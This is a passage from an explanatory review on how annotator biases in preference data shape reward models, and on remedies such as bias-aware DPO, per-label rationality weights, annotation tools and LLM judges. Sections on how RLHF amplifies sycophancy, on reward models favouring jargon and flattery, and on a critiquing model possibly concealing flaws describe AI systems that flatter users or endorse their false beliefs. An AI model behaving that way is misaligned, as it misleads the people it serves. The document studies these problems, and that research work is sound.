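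The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that annotators' preference for unconditional support should grow with their exposure to distressing material, but testing it requires developers' internal records. Outsiders could instead look for the predicted style in models' responses. The paper proposes an audit using 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and borderline safety cases, with at least five responses from each model.

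A pilot would apply these measures to three versions of Tulu 3, a publicly available model. Even a clear result wouldn't show that distressed annotators were the cause, since a company might want its assistant to sound supportive. GPT-4o also supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3, so the pilot could test whether the measures work but not whether the claim about human annotators is true.

Rotating annotators between distressing and neutral work could help if the breaks let them recover, but it might not if it spread the same total strain over more people. To test directly whether distressing material changes labels, researchers could randomly assign people to read distressing or neutral material and then have everyone label the same pairs of responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest a similar comparison between neutral and stressful conditions, but warn that it would need ethical review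 because it could retraumatise participants.

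## Can a reward model tell bias from a different reading of the user's intent?

If working conditions bias many annotators in the same direction, a reward model will learn that bias along with their other preferences. It learns only from the prompts, the responses and the annotators' choices, and a bias can produce exactly the same choices as a sensible reading of what the user wanted.

### Why more labels don't correct a shared bias

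Suppose response A is better than response B by 0.4 points, but B is 200 words longer. Annotators unknowingly give a response b extra points for every additional 100 words. The Bradley–Terry formula then needs another term:

log-odds of choosing A = β × (quality of A − quality of B) + b × (length of A − length of B),

with length in hundreds of words. The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B, and the function σ turns them back into a probability. With β = 1 and b = 0.5, they come to 0.4 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.6, so annotators choose A 35% of the time. Without the bias, they would choose it 60% of the time.

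A developer might hope to fix this by collecting more labels for the pair and taking the majority. That works well against random error and makes a shared bias worse:

| Labels for the pair | Chance that the majority picks A, no length bias | Chance that the majority picks A, with length bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 16% |
| 101 | 98% | 0.1% |

The reward model has the same problem. More labels make its estimate of the gap between A and B more precise, with a standard error of about 0.21 at 100 labels and 0.02 at 10,000, but the estimate converges on −0.6 instead of the true +0.4. Random label flips, like those Wu added to a dataset, shrink the gap without reversing it as long as they affect fewer than half the labels. A shared bias can make the worse response score higher, and in this example it does so once B is more than 80 words longer than A.

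Ferrara and colleagues showed how strongly a model can learn such a bias by simulating annotators who had one. They added signatures to responses from a public dataset and simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured women's names by about one point. They then trained a small model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. Its probability of signing with a woman's name rose from 50% to 96%. The simulated annotators also favoured names associated with Black Americans, although a third of them leaned the other way. Despite this disagreement, the probability of those names rose from 52% to 99%.

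### The same labels from a different belief

Now suppose the annotators have no bias towards length. They think people who send this prompt want detail, and that each extra 100 words is worth 0.5 points to those users. They will put A's advantage at 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 and choose A 35% of the time, as the biased annotators did. Any mixture that adds up to 0.5, such as 0.3 from bias and 0.2 from a belief about the user, produces the same labels.

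When annotators prefer detailed responses, what the developer should do about the labels depends on why they prefer them. If the preference is a bias, the reward model should not learn it. If annotators are right that users want detail, removing the preference would train the assistant to leave out things people need. If annotators sincerely but mistakenly believe that users want detail, the developer should correct the scores and tell annotators more about the users.

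Ferrara and colleagues' proof that the value of length can't be determined from votes applies to this case. Somebody has to decide how much of the annotators' common preference to count as quality. Two natural choices, according to the paper, are to keep a feature as frequent as it was before training on preferences and to set a target for it, such as appearing in half of all responses. The researchers call both normative decisions because they rest on a view about how the assistant ought to behave.

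### What behaviour alone can't settle

The problem extends beyond length and AI training. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017; published at NeurIPS 2018) studies the general problem of inferring what people want from what they do. It models a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's mistakes. An observer sees only the actions that the two produce together.

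For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function entirely. An annotator who always picks the longer response might want long responses and choose well, want short responses and choose wrongly every time, or want nothing in particular and pick the longer one out of habit. More observations wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

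Scientists normally prefer the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By that measure, the crude explanations above are among the simplest possible, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible account of someone's wants and mistakes is also about as simple as one in which the person wants the exact opposite and always fails to get it.

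They also argue that a sensible account is more complex than the crude ones. For example, it would have to specify why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This part is a conjecture and open to doubt. If the shortest description of human behaviour already uses wants and reasoning, the sensible account might be nearly as short as the crude ones. Even then, simplicity wouldn't rule out its mirror image.

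Telling bias from a different reading of the user's intent requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they reason that no observation can supply. They think people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about what somebody else wants. Researchers often assume that people's mistakes are random, but this fails when the mistakes are systematic.

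A more flexible approach is to learn the mistakes from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases (2019)* tested this in simulations with five kinds of bias. Learning how the simulated person made decisions gave better results than assuming the person was perfectly rational or made only random errors. The researchers could check this because they had chosen the true rewards, which nobody can do for a real annotator.

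Preference labels are an easier case than the one Armstrong and Mindermann considered, because developers already make a strong normative assumption. In the Bradley–Terry formula, reversing the sign of β and of every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels are equally consistent with an annotator who reliably picks the worse response. Developers rule out this implausible case by requiring β to be positive. They must still divide b between bias and benefit to the user. Experiments can help, but only when combined with an assumption about what a user could reasonably want.

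### Experiments that can separate bias from intent

Bias is easiest to identify when it comes from the order of responses. No user cares which side of an annotator's screen a response appeared on, so if swapping the sides changes the annotator's choice, the change must come from bias or random error. A preference for the longer response is harder to interpret because some users want longer answers.

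A developer can separate bias from belief by changing what annotators believe. In the example above, the developer could tell them that the user gains nothing from extra length. If the preference for length came entirely from a belief about the user, b should fall to zero and annotators should choose A 60% of the time. If it was all bias, they should still choose A 35% of the time. A result of 50% would mean that b had fallen to 0.2, so about two fifths of the preference was bias.

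Mentioning length in this test could make annotators pay more attention to it or lead them to guess what the developer hopes to find. Malaviya and colleagues' annotators cited length and style less often when they had context, which is a little evidence that beliefs about the user matter. A checklist may also have contributed to that result.

Matched pairs, such as the same advice with and without bullet points, keep differences in quality out of the estimate of the bias b. But an annotator who prefers the bullet points could still be thinking of the user, so the best design combines matched pairs with a description of who is asking. For example, bullet points are little use to somebody who will hear the answer read aloud, so annotators who still prefer them after learning this are probably following their own taste.

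Asking annotators for their reasons is cheaper but less reliable. Wu cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. Wu's own crowd workers often explained choices they hadn't made. Stated reasons can suggest what to test, but an annotator who says "the user needs detail" may have thought of that reason after choosing.

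These experiments can all show that annotators acted on a belief about the user. To find out whether the belief was right, a developer has to compare the annotators' labels with the choices of actual users.

### When annotators imagine different users

Annotators may also picture the same user differently, one as a novice and another as an expert. A reward model receives only their combined choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or how they understood the instructions.

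Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on unlimited labels ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other responses, if every pair is equally likely to be compared. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average benefit to users.

Suppose that 60% of annotators imagine a novice asking about recursion and 40% imagine an expert. These happen to be the true proportions of users, and every annotator picks the response that is worth more to the user they imagine. A developer might compare only a plain and a technical explanation, or might also include a page from a programming manual:

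| Response | Value to a novice | Value to an expert | Average value | Wins, two responses | Wins, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 60% | 60% |
| Technical | 1 | 4 | 2.2 | 40% | 70% |
| Manual page | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | – | 20% |

When annotators compare only the two explanations, the plain one ranks first, although the technical one is worth nearly twice as much on average. A label counts the same whether the difference to the user is one point or four. Adding the manual page, which nobody considers the best response, reverses the order because the technical explanation beats it every time, while the plain one beats it only 60% of the time. The ranking therefore depends on which other responses the developer included.

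None of these annotators is biased, and as a group they are right about who is asking. A reward model trained on their labels can still favour the wrong response. If the technical explanation were worth only 0.5 to an expert instead of 4, annotators would give the same labels when comparing it with the plain one, but the plain explanation would now be better on average, by 1.2 to 0.8. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses correctly by average benefit from comparisons like these, however many there are.

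Random error can help, because annotators make fewer mistakes when one response is much better than the other. With Bradley–Terry errors at β = 1, annotators who imagine an expert choose the technical explanation 98% of the time, while those who imagine a novice choose the plain one 73% of the time. The plain explanation then wins 45% of comparisons, so the ranking of the two responses matches their average benefit. At β = 3, annotators make fewer errors, so the plain explanation wins 57% of comparisons and the ranking is wrong again.

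The two orders match if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, independently of the others. They are likely to differ when something matters a lot to a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly high-income and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which spares most users a minor inconvenience but could leave poorer students unaware of how they can afford college.

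Borda counts also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the table, annotators who imagine a novice could claim to prefer the manual page to the technical explanation. That would cut the technical explanation's wins to 40% and put the plain explanation first. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but a group of users who wanted to influence a product might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found that hidden context affected reward models trained on HH-RLHF, where some labels record which response was more helpful and others which was more harmless. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model. A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher on 52.4% of these prompts, and one trained only on harmlessness labels did so on 3.7%. The figure for a model trained on both sets of labels was 25.1%,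 because it was trained without information about which standard each annotator had applied.

They then trained reward models to output a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness labels and 77% when it was trained on harmlessness labels, but only 53% when it was trained on both. A reward model can therefore help detect when annotators disagree because of something missing from its input. It can't show whether the cause is bias or a different idea of the user, and it would miss a bias that all annotators share, since that wouldn't make them disagree.

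### Where reward models and people disagree

Reward models favored padding and jargon more than people did in the matched pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues created. The pairs also covered structure, flattery and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). The researchers compared majority human judgments with those of four reward models trained on the Skywork collection of preference data, and with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as LLM judges.

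The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons overall. The rate was lowest for structure, at 12.6%, and above 50% for jargon and vagueness. For jargon, the models agreed with people no more often than chance would predict. If people and reward models had picked the response with more jargon at the same rates as they did, but independently of each other, they would have disagreed on about 48% of pairs.

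Reward models can also match people on average while disagreeing with them on individual pairs. The reward models chose flattering responses about as often as people did, yet they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the flattery pairs. LLM judges chose the flattering response roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. They also differed most from people on length and vagueness.

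Some of this disagreement may come from the human labels, because many of the majorities were only two to one. Among pairs with a clear majority, the published agreement rates imply that all three annotators agreed on about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the flattery pairs. The figure was 57% for vagueness, but the researchers judged those pairs themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge. They knew what they were testing, so independent experts might have judged the pairs differently.

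The reward models' preferences may come from their training data, where annotators favoured structured responses. Annotators also slightly favoured jargon, choosing the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. People disliked jargon in the matched pairs, so jargon in the training data may have come with more expert content. A reward model trained on those labels could easily learn to score the jargon highly instead of the expertise. This explanation is plausible but not proven, since the researchers didn't retrain a reward model without the suspect pairs.

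They did test a remedy that changes the data. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. The response that annotators had originally chosen stayed the preferred one, so the feature now appeared only on the losing side. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these examples per feature, sometimes with additional ordinary pairs. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

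| Feature | Change in how often models preferred it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in the models' scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. But only the drops for vagueness and jargon were large enough to rule out chance. Disagreement rose slightly for structure and flattery, probably because the reward models hadn't preferred these features more than people did. Training on all the examples for length, jargon and vagueness together also worked. For instance, the models' preference for longer responses fell by about 15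 points and ended closer to people's.

The method assumes that the feature is undesirable, because every new example trains the reward model to rate the response with the feature as worse. That assumption seems safe for vagueness in answers to research questions. It is more doubtful for jargon, because a specialist may want it and the crowd workers whose votes formed the human majorities weren't choosing for specialists. The next section covers training methods that adjust for bias in other ways.

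### How training can enlarge a small bias

A slight bias in the labels can have a large effect on the finished assistant. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens for prompts in which the user holds a false belief. They divided responses into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it, and measured annotators' bias as the average log-odds of choosing an endorsing response over a correcting one. If the labels fit the Bradley–Terry formula and there are enough of them, the reward model gives endorsing responses higher scores on average exactly when this measure is above zero.

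The average log-odds can favor a different side than a count of wins does. Suppose annotators compare one endorsing response with ten equally common corrections. They choose the endorsing response 60% of the time against nine of the corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is exceptionally clear. The endorsing response wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, because the strong preference for the tenth correction outweighs the nine slight preferences for the endorsing response.

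Reinforcement learning can then enlarge the difference in scores. It could do this for the comforting responses that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect annotators prefer when under strain. Suppose every endorsing response scores 0.5 points more than every correction, and λ, the strength of the penalty for drifting, is 0.25. By the same idealised formula, training multiplies the odds of endorsing the belief by e^(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4. A model that endorsed it 30% of the time would now do so 76% of the time. A model that reliably gave the right answer, endorsing the belief only 1% of the time, would rise to just 7%.

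If scores vary among both endorsing and correcting responses, the gap between the two averages predicts whether training makes a model more or less sycophantic only when the training is light. Stronger training gives more weight to the highest-scoring responses, so a few endorsing responses with very high scores can make the model more sycophantic even if corrections score higher on average.

To see how common these gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or an objection to the model's answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The corrections scored higher on average for most prompts, but the endorsements scored higher for roughly 30% to 40%.

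The gap also predicted what happened when a reward model picked the best of several new responses. Picking from more responses made the chosen one more likely to endorse the error on prompts where endorsement had scored higher, and less likely on the others. This supports the link between scores and behaviour, but Shapira and colleagues didn't measure bias in the labels used to train the reward models. The models may have learned to favour agreement from prompts where the user was right.

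Annotators who reward agreement with a false belief may want to support the user or may share the belief. Shapira and colleagues point out that if shared beliefs matter, people who judge responses to their own prompts should favour agreement more than strangers do. Results from Chatbot Arena's voters fit that prediction, but a proper test would have the person who wrote the prompt and strangers judge the same pairs of responses.

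## What reduces these errors, and how well does it work?

Annotators can reward agreement with a false belief because they share it, because they read in a hurry or because they think the user wants support. These causes produce the same label but need different remedies. A fact-checking tool might correct an annotator who shares the belief, but it wouldn't change the label of one who knows the belief is false and wants to be kind. Developers can try to reduce these errors when they collect labels, choose which ones to keep or train a model on them. They can also have a language model judge the responses instead.

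### Clearer instructions and more ways to answer

The simplest remedy is to tell annotators more precisely what to judge. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recommend practice rounds in which annotators can ask questions and get feedback. They also suggest keeping tasks short to avoid tiring people, and running a small pilot to see whether disagreements come from unclear instructions. These steps should reduce careless mistakes and misreadings of the task, but Kraus and Kroll present them as established research practice, not as findings from an experiment on preference labels.

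More detailed criteria can also make labels worse. Kraus and Kroll recount how UCLA researchers sorted television programmes by violence and focused on getting high agreement. Their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A rubric for AI responses could fail the same way. If it rewards every response that gives three reasons, annotators will agree even on prompts where the user wanted only one.

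Annotators need a way to say that they have no view on a pair or don't know enough to judge it, because otherwise they may fall back on something visible, such as length. Suppose annotators have no view on 20% of pairs and pick the longer response in 70% of those. The win rate of longer responses across the dataset is then 4 percentage points higher than if annotators had guessed randomly on those pairs. A tie option would remove that bias if annotators used it honestly, though some would also use it to avoid reading. A separate "cannot tell" option is useful because it lets a developer send only those pairs to a specialist, without wasting money on pairs where the responses are equally good.

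Written reasons give developers something to check, but Wu's crowd workers readily explained choices they hadn't made. Repeating items is a better way to find unstable labels. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset, since retesting everything would be expensive, but they don't say how much testing is enough. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, repeats made up 75 of 1,047 judgements, about 7%. Repeats won't reveal a consistent bias, such as always picking the longer response, because the annotator will choose the same way each time.

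Specialists can recognise a wrong legal or medical claim that a crowd worker would miss, but they cost more and still have some biases. The attorneys in *JudgmentBench* mostly stopped preferring the better documents once the weaker ones were longer. Specialists may also overestimate how much a beginner would understand, so they are better suited to checking facts than to guessing what a beginner wanted.

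### Tools that help annotators find mistakes

Developers can also have a language model point out possible mistakes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), annotators found more flaws in answers when they could read model-written critiques. Most of the flaws they reported came directly from those critiques, so they could easily have missed a flaw that the model overlooked or concealed.

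Relying on a model is riskier when the model argues for its own answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Khan and others in which a model argued for one answer and was wrong half the time. When the model was stronger, judges agreed with it more often and were less accurate.

Recchia and colleagues tested whether reading arguments for both sides would help. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They chose an answer, talked to the model and then chose again. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

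Participants who had read both sides were right 73% of the time after the conversation, compared with 69% for the others. The planned analysis found no significant benefit, and both groups would have done at least as well by accepting the model's answers, which were right 75% of the time. Reading both sides helped when the model was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Reading both sides also made participants' estimates of their own accuracy somewhat worse.

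Recchia and colleagues told half the participants about a possible £6 bonus, which had no significant effect. But the incentive was odd because it depended on whether the same model would answer similar questions better after imitating how a participant questioned it, and nobody earned the bonus.

In a second study, participants checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching the web, and some also received the model's advice on how to do the research. The advice did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after searching, even when the answers were wrong. Web access may therefore help annotators less than one would hope, especially if they look for confirmation.

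Those participants were checking factual answers. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, tested a tool for preference labeling. It uses GPT-4 to split each response into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and links similar claims across the two responses. An annotator can then compare the responses point by point without remembering two long texts.

The researchers recruited 160 people, who each made five comparisons with the tool and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. Participants' choices matched existing labels from HH-RLHF 66.3% of the time with the tool and 61.6% without it. This 4.7-point gain rose to 6.4 points when the researchers excluded answers that participants felt completely certain about. Each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average with the tool. At the study's rate of £6 for about half an hour, the extra time costs roughly £1.30 per additional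 matching label.

That is cheap compared with hiring more annotators. If all pairs were equally hard and errors were independent, a majority of three ordinary labels would match the HH-RLHF labels about 67% of the time, for three times the price. But the HH-RLHF labels also came from annotators, so the experiment measured agreement with earlier annotators, not with users. The researchers used only ten pairs, and avoided specialist subjects and large differences in length. They also say the tool isn't well suited to judging tone or style, which account for much of what makes a response flattering.

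The table compares measures that researchers have tested against a control:

| Measure | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the user (Malaviya and colleagues) | AI responses | Agreement rose 2.7 to 8.7 points, but only the largest gain was significant |
| Splitting responses into claims (Shi and colleagues) | AI responses | Matches with existing labels rose 4.7 points |
| Teaching a measure of quality (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | Paths in a game | Choices moved towards the measure, with mixed effects on training |
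| Arguments for both answers (Recchia and colleagues) | Factual answers | No overall gain |
| Model-written critiques (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*) | Flaws in answers | Annotators found more flaws |
| A bonus for accuracy (Beck and colleagues) | Values in a table | No gain |

Only the first two rows concern preference labels for AI responses. Support for practice rounds, written reasons, tie options and repeated items comes mainly from survey research and common sense. Letting annotators finish a conversation before judging it looks promising, but Zhang, Knox and Choi tested this with simulated users.

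### Dropping unreliable labels

After collecting labels, a developer can delete or reverse those that look wrong. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares 13 methods for doing this. The methods identify suspect labels with an LLM judge, a reward model or a simple rule. Any bias in the check can carry over to the labels that remain. For example, an LLM judge that favors flattering responses might flag labels from annotators who resisted flattery.

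Another option is to drop weak preferences. After the three-day retest, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* built and tested its model using only choices that participants had called "much better", which left 291 of the 673 pairs in which participants had a preference. The remaining labels were probably more reliable, but participants repeated even slight preferences more often than chance would predict. Dropping weak preferences also removes evidence that two responses are close in value, which a reward model can't learn from strong preferences alone.

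Filtering does the most harm when annotators disagree because users differ. Suppose 70 novices and 30 experts judge two answers to "Explain recursion" for themselves. With the earlier values and β = 1, about 63 of them choose the plain answer and 37 the technical one. A developer who drops the minority labels removes about 8 from novices who chose against their own interests, along with 29 from experts who chose correctly. The remaining labels are unanimous, but they no longer show that some users need the technical answer.

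Kraus and Kroll suggest using the type of task to decide whether to treat disagreement as error. If annotators are counting how often a name appears in a document, disagreement means somebody made a mistake. If they are identifying sexist language, they have to draw on their own experience and beliefs, so a developer should keep the disagreement. Preference labels often combine both kinds of judgement. An annotator might choose a response because it gives the correct dose of a medicine or because its tone seems right for a worried patient. Asking about accuracy separately would let a developer filter the factual judgements for mistakes and leave the others unchanged.

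Removing inconsistent annotators altogether is no simpler. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent annotators were, so developers can't easily screen for inconsistency when hiring. They also leave open whether filtering out inconsistent people would improve a trained model. To find out, a developer would have to train one model on the filtered labels and another on an equally large random sample of labels, then ask users which model's responses they preferred.

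### Giving suspect labels less weight

A developer can also keep a suspect label but let it count for less. Horter and colleagues do this by giving each label its own rationality parameter β:

1. An LLM judge estimates D, the probability that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias.
2. The formula β = logistic(k(θ − D)) turns this estimate into a value between 0 and 1. The logistic function is the same as σ in the Bradley–Terry formula. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k controls how sharply β falls as D rises.
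3. The reward model trains on all the labels, using each label's own β in the Bradley–Terry formula.
4. The assistant then trains on the reward model's scores as usual.

D depends on both the question and the response the annotator chose. For example, many people fall for the gambler's fallacy and believe that a coin is "due" to land heads after a run of tails. An annotator who avoids this mistake should get a low D, even on a question that tends to cause it. The method can therefore learn from people who get difficult questions right.

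For example, if k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, while one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. If three annotators choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer, the best fit with β fixed at 1 scores the biased answer 1.1 points higher. If the judge assigns a D of 0.9 to the three biased choices and 0.1 to the correct one, the correct answer instead scores about 3.6 points higher. If the judge mistakenly swaps these values, the biased answer's lead grows from 1.1 to about 5.8 points.

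Horter and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of about 29,000 multiple-choice questions designed to expose cognitive biases. They reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one, then simulated annotators who usually preferred the biased answer. Their main experiment used three biased labels for every correct one. The table shows how often the trained models gave the correct answer:

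| Biased labels for each correct label | β fixed at 1 | Variable β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The model was right 42.4% of the time before any of this training, so training with a variable β raised its accuracy rather than just making it fall less. The method had no significant effect on TruthfulQA, a separate test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. On a second dataset, it again beat training with a fixed β, but its improvement over the original model wasn't significant on a test set of only 21 questions.

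The improvement depended on how well the judge could recognise each type of bias. For the 21 types that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the method raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with fixed β. For the four types that the judge detected with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most 1 percentage point.

These questions had correct answers, which made the problem easier than ordinary preference labelling, where no answer key shows whether a stranger wanted 50 words or 500. The researchers used known answers to choose k and θ. They also used a small set of labelled examples for each type of bias to correct the judge when it systematically confused the two responses. A developer with real labels would have to create such examples first. The experiments didn't use labels from human annotators, whose mistakes may be less clear-cut than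 a textbook fallacy.

### Subtracting a named bias

Ferrara and colleagues take a different approach with BA-DPO. It extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training an assistant on preference labels without a separate reward model. The developer names an attribute, such as length, and the method adds one parameter b for annotators' bias towards it:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + b[a(A) − a(B)]).

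Here a is 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The score s comes from the assistant and rises as training makes a response more likely. The method learns b while training the assistant.

Suppose b is 0.8 and two responses have equal scores. The formula then predicts that annotators will choose the longer one 69% of the time, so a 69% majority for the longer one doesn't train the assistant to write longer answers. A choice of the shorter response goes against the predicted bias, so at equal scores it has about 2.2 times as much influence on training as a choice of the longer one.

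Researchers can't tell from the labels how much of the average preference is bias, so by default the method is meant to keep the attribute about as common in the assistant's responses as it was before preference training.

In a simulation where annotators favoured certain names, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that ordinary DPO had produced. When the labels came with annotators' identities, BA-DPO also estimated each person's bias accurately, but this made almost no difference to the trained assistant. A developer could use the estimates to find biased annotators, although Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating these estimates as personal data.

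They then used 30,847 labels from 227 real annotators in MultiPref, counting a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The table shows the results for two models. "Reliance on length" is how much more accurately a model predicted new labels when the responses differed greatly in length than when they didn't:

| Training | Small model, tokens | Reliance on length | Large model, tokens | Reliance on length |
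|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| Ordinary DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| BA-DPO, one shared b | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |
| An earlier correction for length | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the added length and most of the reliance on length. The earlier method shortened answers more but overcorrected, since its models predicted labels less well when answers differed in length. At its recommended strength, the earlier method cut the small model's answers to 138 tokens and raised the share with formatting to 70%, from 58% before preference training. BA-DPO corrects only for attributes that the developer names, so other biases could remain.

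Ferrara and colleagues used a reward model, rather than users, to judge whether the shorter answers were better. For the large model, the reward model ranked the methods in order of answer length, so its scores can't establish which answers were better.

### Who decides what counts as bias?

Both methods can reduce a preference that annotators share, but in both, someone other than the user defines bias. In Horter and colleagues' method, the researchers choose which biases to look for, and an LLM judge then decides whether each label shows one. With BA-DPO, a developer names an attribute and decides how common it should be. Matched training examples like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues also depend on which features a developer considers undesirable.

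Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They reply that they allow it only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence of correcting the gambler's fallacy, because someone making that mistake would probably accept the correction. It is a weaker defence of correcting a preference for praise or length, because some users want those things.

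Ferrara and colleagues say that the choice of attribute should involve the people it affects. Even a well-chosen attribute can be too broad. For example, a single value of b for length applies both to someone who wants a quick tip and to someone who has asked for a thorough explanation. A developer could set different values for different kinds of request, but would still need evidence from users to choose them.

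### Letting a language model judge

LLM judges cost less than annotators and don't get tired. Horter and colleagues point out that language models don't work under the time pressure that encourages people to take mental shortcuts, but can still pick up cognitive biases from human text and preferences. Some of LLM judges' biases are stronger than people's, such as the preference for flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured.

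*TaP* (2025) compared labels on 300 prompts and found that people agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time and LLM annotators more than 90%. People and LLMs agreed in around 80% of cases, with a high of 90.33%. The paper concludes that LLM labels reliably reflect human preferences. But LLM annotators may agree with each other partly because they learned from similar data and share its errors.

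Combining several judges may not help much, for the same reason. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts 75.3% of the time on 100 samples, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 73.9% of the time. A majority vote of three LLM judges matched the experts only 69.2% of the time. The sample was too small to show that voting lowered agreement with the experts, but the results give no sign that the judges' errors cancelled out.

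The judges were also stricter than the experts. When the experts said a response failed a rubric criterion, the judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but they were less likely to agree when the experts said it had passed. The researchers suspect that people and models treat partly met criteria differently. When a rubric supplies the training reward, an assistant may have to state every point to satisfy a judge, even points a knowledgeable reader would have understood anyway.

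People and models can also divide the work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested how well different procedures reproduced its own human-verified labels. People working without language-model tools matched those labels 81% or 76% of the time, depending on the type of task. Language models guided by human labels reached 87% and 77%, and adding relevant labelled examples raised this to 93% and 84%. The advantage over people alone was clearest on objective tasks, where a model with tools can check facts. Because the reference labels came from the same project, the results measure agreement with that project's standards, not with what users wanted.

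*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests more directly whether LLM judges can identify what users want. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored information about the participant. GPT-5.2 then had to predict each choice from the query, both answers and the same information.

The LLM judge was right 58.1% of the time, even though the test included only strong preferences. Always choosing the answer without personal information would have been right 55.0% of the time, and with 291 pairs, chance could easily explain the difference. The judge tended to overvalue personalisation. When the researchers showed it each pair in both orders, it chose the personalised answer in 67.2% of comparisons, while participants chose it in 45.0%. Having more information about the users didn't help the judge identify when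 they wanted that information used. The researchers had selected pairs in which personal information made a large difference, so LLM judges may do better on ordinary prompts.

Written principles helped only slightly. The researchers used a language model to derive criteria from some participants' choices, such as whether an answer made unjustified assumptions about the user. Giving the judge these criteria raised its accuracy from 58.1% to 59.6%. Principles make the standard easier to inspect and debate, but the judge still has to weigh them for each user.

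The researchers got much better results when they learned those weights from people's choices. A simple formula that combined the criteria predicted new participants' choices 72.8% of the time, close to the 73.9% of strong preferences that people repeated after three days. The two largest weights were for having more headings and being longer. The formula predicts what users choose, including any bias they have towards long and well-formatted answers.
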